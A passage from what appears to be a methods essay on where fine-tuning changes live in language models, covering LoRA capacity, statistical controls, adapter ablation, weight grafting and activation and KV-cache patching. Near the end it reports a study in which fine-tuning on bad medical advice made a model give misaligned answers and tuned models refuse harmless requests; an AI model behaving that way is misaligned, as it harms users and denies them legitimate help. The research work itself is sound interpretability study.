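Some tasks need a higher-rank change than a small adapter can make. Swapping two outputs took a rank-1 change, but swapping 50 separate pairs in a wider linear network would take a rank-50 change to either matrix, so a rank-10 adapter would leave most of the pairs wrong. In a deep nonlinear network, adapters at several sites might each make part of the change, so the rank needed at any one site is hard to predict.

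Other tasks require a lot of information that the model can't already have. A million random ten-digit numbers contain about 33 million bits, so at two bits per parameter an adapter would need nearly 17 million parameters to store them. Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first, then learned more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity. Xu and Zhang saw a similar effect when they trained OPT-1.3b on all 27,300 examples of a reading task instead of 1,000. Full fine-tuning reached 81.2%, while training a random 0.001% of the weights reached 72.2%.

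Having enough parameters may not help if they are all in one part of the network. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, adapters on the late layers learned far fewer invented facts than adapters of the same total size spread over all layers. Steering vectors also have limits. In the image experiments, a LoRA adapter of the same size reproduced more of the gain from supervised fine-tuning than the vectors did, but no more of the gain from reinforcement learning.

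The order of the layers imposes another limit. Suppose a model has to recall which country a city is in, and then that country's currency, before it writes the next word. If it learns the city's country only in the last few layers, the earlier layers that could have looked up the currency have already run by the time the country is available. The model might still succeed by writing down the country first, since every layer could then use it. Whether training only the late layers is enough can therefore depend on whether the test lets the model write out its steps.

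## Which controls would turn a fine-tuning comparison into evidence about location?

When an engineer trains several parts of a model separately and one gives the best score, the ability may depend on that part, or the part may have had more parameters, a better learning rate or a lucky random seed. Controls can rule out explanations like these, but even a fully controlled comparison shows only where training works well. Claims about where the trained model computes something need further tests.

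### Controls for a fair comparison

Matching the number of trainable parameters rules out the explanation that one site did better only because it had more capacity. With LoRA, this usually means raising the rank at the smaller site, as in the comparison of attention and the MLP on Llama-3.1-8B. When the matrices differ in size, no setting can match both the rank and the parameter count, so a careful study compares the sites once at equal rank and once at equal parameter count, and checks that the same site does better both times.

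A separate learning-rate search for each site rules out the possibility that one site scored best only because a shared rate happened to suit it. Every site should get the same number of rates, because more attempts bring more chances of a lucky score. If a site does best at the highest rate tried, the search was too narrow, since a higher rate might have worked better. Billa used an equal-step control for a different purpose, to check whether some layers change more only because they receive larger updates.

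Several random seeds show how much the score varies when the site stays the same. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher averages each of two sites over n seeds, the difference between them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\ \text{points}$$

With three seeds this is 0.8 points, so a lead of one point means little. Eight seeds reduce it to 0.5.

Three seeds also make error bars unreliable. Ramnauth and Scassellati calculated 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed runs. Three runs allow 27 equally likely samples, one of which is the lowest run repeated three times and another the highest run repeated three times. Each makes up 3.7% of the samples, more than the 2.5% that the usual method cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. All three runs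 fall on the same side of the true median one time in four, so this "95%" interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

Some of the results are large enough for this not to matter. Early layers beat late ones at learning new words by 20.9 points, with an interval of 17.2 to 23.6. But the 5.1-point lead of late layers over middle ones at learning behavioural rules has an interval of 0.8 to 10.4 and could easily be chance.

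A random-site baseline rules out the explanation that training any small part would have worked as well. Each random site should contain the same number and kinds of modules as the chosen site. Many random sites are needed because a chosen site that is no better than the others still has a one in four chance of beating three random sites, but only a one in 20 chance of beating 19.

The model's score before fine-tuning shows how much of the final performance it already had. A fair baseline test uses the same questions and grader, with a prompt that explains the answer format or includes worked examples, so that learning the format doesn't count as learning the task.

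Tests of older abilities show whether a site has the best average score only because it causes less forgetting.

Testing transfer to held-out examples rules out memorisation of the training answers or their wording. It also helps to test similar-looking questions where the new knowledge shouldn't apply, but a model can score higher on these by being too cautious. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore counted how often the model gave the cautious answer when it shouldn't have. In the causal task, it never answered "no causal effect" on the 4,800 questions where there was an effect, so caution did not explain its scores there.

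### Picking the best of many layers

A study that trains each layer separately and reports the best one has another problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If a model answers 37.5% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.375\times0.625}{1319}}=0.0133$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose all 32 layers are equally good places to train and their errors are independent. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would appear about 2.8 points better than average. It would score around 40.3% and the worst layer around 34.7%, although there is no real difference between them.

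In practice, the errors are not independent, because every layer faces the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. Suppose that any two of the trained models disagree about 23% of the time on whether a question gets a correct answer. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would disagree 47% of the time, so the correlation between their results is 0.5. The scores then vary around their shared average by only

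$$1.33\times\sqrt{1-0.5}=0.94\ \text{points}$$

and the best of 32 layers appears about 2.0 points better than average instead of 2.8.

Seed noise, by contrast, increases the best layer's apparent advantage. If each layer gets one training run, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the total standard deviation is √(0.94² + 1²) = 1.37 points. This brings the apparent advantage back up to 2.8 points.

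Even when layers really differ, the best-scoring layer's lead is partly due to chance. Suppose the layers' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-scoring layer will appear 3.5 points above the mean, but only about 1.2 of those points are real. Another 1.2 come from a lucky seed and 1.1 from questions that happened to suit that model.

Testing the same trained models on new questions removes the 1.1 points, because the winner is no more likely than any other model to be lucky on the new questions. It doesn't remove the advantage from a lucky seed, because the model hasn't changed. To remove that too, the researcher has to retrain the chosen layer with new seeds and test it on new questions.

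This safeguard probably failed in *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (2025). Chen, Yao and colleagues trained adapters on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then looked for a layer above which they could remove them. They compared 32 cut-offs on validation questions and used the best one on the test. GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.3%, a gain of 16 questions. But they list 1,319 validation questions and 1,319 test questions, and GSM8K has only one set of that size in addition to its larger training set, so they probably chose the cut-off on the test questions. The gain is also only about one standard error.

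Another way to avoid the problem is to choose which sites to compare before seeing the results, as Ramnauth and Scassellati did for their main comparisons. They also tested the whole pattern by shuffling the task labels 10,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 produced differences between tasks as large as the real ones, so the evidence that the best depth depends on the task doesn't come from only a few favourable comparisons.

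### Freezing the site and training the rest

To test whether a site has to change for a model to learn a task, a researcher has to freeze that site and train everything else. If the model still learns the task, the site did not have to change, though the model may still rely on the site's frozen weights.

If a model fails to learn a task while a site is frozen, the researcher needs to freeze an equally large site elsewhere for comparison, because freezing any site leaves fewer weights to train. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied this control to layers associated with a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, and found that freezing them helped preserve refusal under light training but not under heavier training. Whether a model can learn without changing a site may therefore depend on how much it is trained.

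*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared training the layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat that it had identified as critical with training other layers. The loss fell faster with the critical layers and came close to the result of full fine-tuning. This supports training those layers when only a few can change, but it doesn't show that they are necessary for learning the task, because the other layers may only learn it more slowly.

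### Removing trained adapters

With LoRA, a researcher can easily undo training in one place by setting a single adapter to zero and leaving the others alone. If the new behaviour disappears, the finished model relies on the change made there.

*Frames2LoRA* (2026) removed adapters layer by layer in a system that turns videos into adapters for a vision-language model. Removing the adapters from some early layers barely affected the score, even though those adapters were relatively large. Removing them from several later layers lowered it more. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* removed adapters from a small Qwen model by type of matrix. Removing those on the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the total effect, compared with about 27% each for the query and key matrices.

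Removing an adapter after training can give a different result from never training it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for English-to-Chinese translation, and with all its adapters it scored 33.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Removing the upper adapters after training raised the score to 35.8, but training adapters on only the first 20 layers gave 33.3. The lower adapters may have learned something different because the upper ones were being trained at the same time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the upper adapters mostly teach the model to imitate the format of the training answers.

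Removing one adapter at a time can also miss redundant layers. If two layers have learned the same fact and either is enough to produce the answer, removing one adapter has no effect, so neither layer seems to matter. But adding either adapter alone to the model before fine-tuning produces the answer, so each layer seems to account for all of the learning and their contributions add up to 200%.

Tsoy and Konstantinov found similar discrepancies in image classifiers. The contributions of individual blocks to encoding a shortcut usually added up to more than 100%, while their contributions to forgetting useful features added up to less than 100%. No single block accounted for all of either effect. Researchers therefore need to test groups of layers as well as single ones.

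### Transplanting the trained weights

Copying trained weights into the base model tests whether that change alone can produce the new behaviour. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) developed a version that switches between the old and new weights as the model processes text. They trained four small language models on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

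Using the new weights only for the first actor's name and the last word of the prompt nearly restored the fully trained model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. The new weights were therefore both sufficient and necessary at these positions. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, which makes success easier but doesn't change the overall pattern.

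They then looked for the matrices that mattered at the last word. Copying matrices into the base model would have mixed up learning a fact with learning how to handle this kind of question, so they trained one model on sentences that always named the two actors in the same order and another on sentences with both orders. Models that learn a fact in one order usually can't recall it in the other, so the first model had learned the task but not the reversed facts. In Gemma and Llama, copying the second model's attention output matrices and MLPs from the last quarter of the layers into the first model recovered most of the missing performance.

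Transplanting weights and patching activations can identify different parts of the model. For example, suppose fine-tuning makes layer 3 write a new signal to the residual stream, and layer 12 passes it on with unchanged weights. Copying layer 12's activations from the tuned model into the base model carries the signal across, but copying its weights does nothing. A weight transplant recreates the signal only if it includes layer 3.

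Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found this kind of split when they compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on tasks that included following an instruction to write entirely in capital letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while transplanting weights mostly picked out MLP neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads in the tuned model badly damaged its performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage than disabling the heads, and restoring them recovered more of the behaviour.

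The two sets of parts seem to be connected. Sun and colleagues traced which neurons supplied each of the top 20 heads, and on average, transplanting had also identified about half of those neurons. Across all six tasks, the average was 35%. They chose these tasks because a single direction in the residual stream could represent each instruction reliably, so other instructions may work differently.

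Exact transplants are also slow when there are many neurons to test. For the 8-billion-parameter model, testing every neuron this way took more than five days. A gradient-based approximation took about five seconds, but the two methods agreed on only 53% of the top 1,000 neurons.

### Patching activations between the base and tuned models

Researchers can also patch activations between the base and tuned models while running both on the same text. Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the new behaviour. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model tests whether the tuned model relies on the activations they replace.

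As a model reads, it caches each token's attention keys and values, which later tokens draw on. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained LoRA adapters on three models for 12 tasks, then had each model generate text with the adapter while using the cache computed without it, and vice versa.

In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice made it give misaligned answers to other questions 7.2% of the time. The base model never gave such answers on its own, but it did so 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. About two thirds of the effect therefore carried over, although the base model's own weights still generated every word.

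Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests also generally carried over, and mostly disappeared when the tuned model used the base model's cache. Abilities such as extracting structured data or converting spelling to pronunciation mostly did not, and seemed to depend on the tuned weights being active while the model wrote its answer.

The cache covers every layer, so these results distinguish between processing the prompt and generating the answer but don't identify a particular depth. They also depend on how the model was trained, since the tuned models relied less on their caches with a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning.

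Patching can create behaviour that neither model has. In *Represented but misread* (2026), patching usually moved one model's score towards the other's. At layer 14 of OLMo 2, for instance, it moved the base model from −0.12 to −0.59 and the tuned model from −0.50 to −0.02, but both patched scores are slightly outside the range of the original two. In a second model, Apertus, patching at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, far below the tuned model's −0.04. In one task, Loos and Eberle found that using the base model's cache throughout made 17% to 41% of the tuned models' answers collapse into repetition. A lost ability is only evidence that the replaced part was necessary if the model still works normally in other ways.

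Statistical methods for picking a layer can also make an effect look more local than it is. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect on preferences was strongest in the middle layers. Chaudhury then used LASSO regression to predict this effect from how much each layer's activations had changed, and the regression kept only layer 8 of the 16. But LASSO often keeps one of several correlated layers and drops the others. Layer 8's coefficient was also negative, so larger changes there went with a smaller effect.

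### The strongest claim each design supports

The claims in this table apply to the model, task and training method in the experiment. They assume that the researcher used the controls described above and did not pick the site because of its score on the same test.

| Design | Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the site | The model learns the task and can apply it to new cases | This site suffices here |
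| Train the site and many random sites of the same size | The site clearly beats the random ones | This site is a better place to train than most others of its size |
| Freeze the site and train the rest, then freeze an equally large site elsewhere | Learning fails only when this site is frozen | This site has to change for the model to learn the task |
| Copy the site's trained weights into the base model | The new behaviour appears | The change at this site is enough to produce the behaviour |
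| Remove the site's adapter from the tuned model | The new behaviour disappears but other abilities remain | The tuned model relies on the change at this site |
| Patch the site's activations from the tuned model into the base model | The new behaviour appears | This site carries enough information to produce the behaviour |
| Patch the site's activations from the base model into the tuned model | The new behaviour disappears but other abilities remain | This site is needed for this computation |
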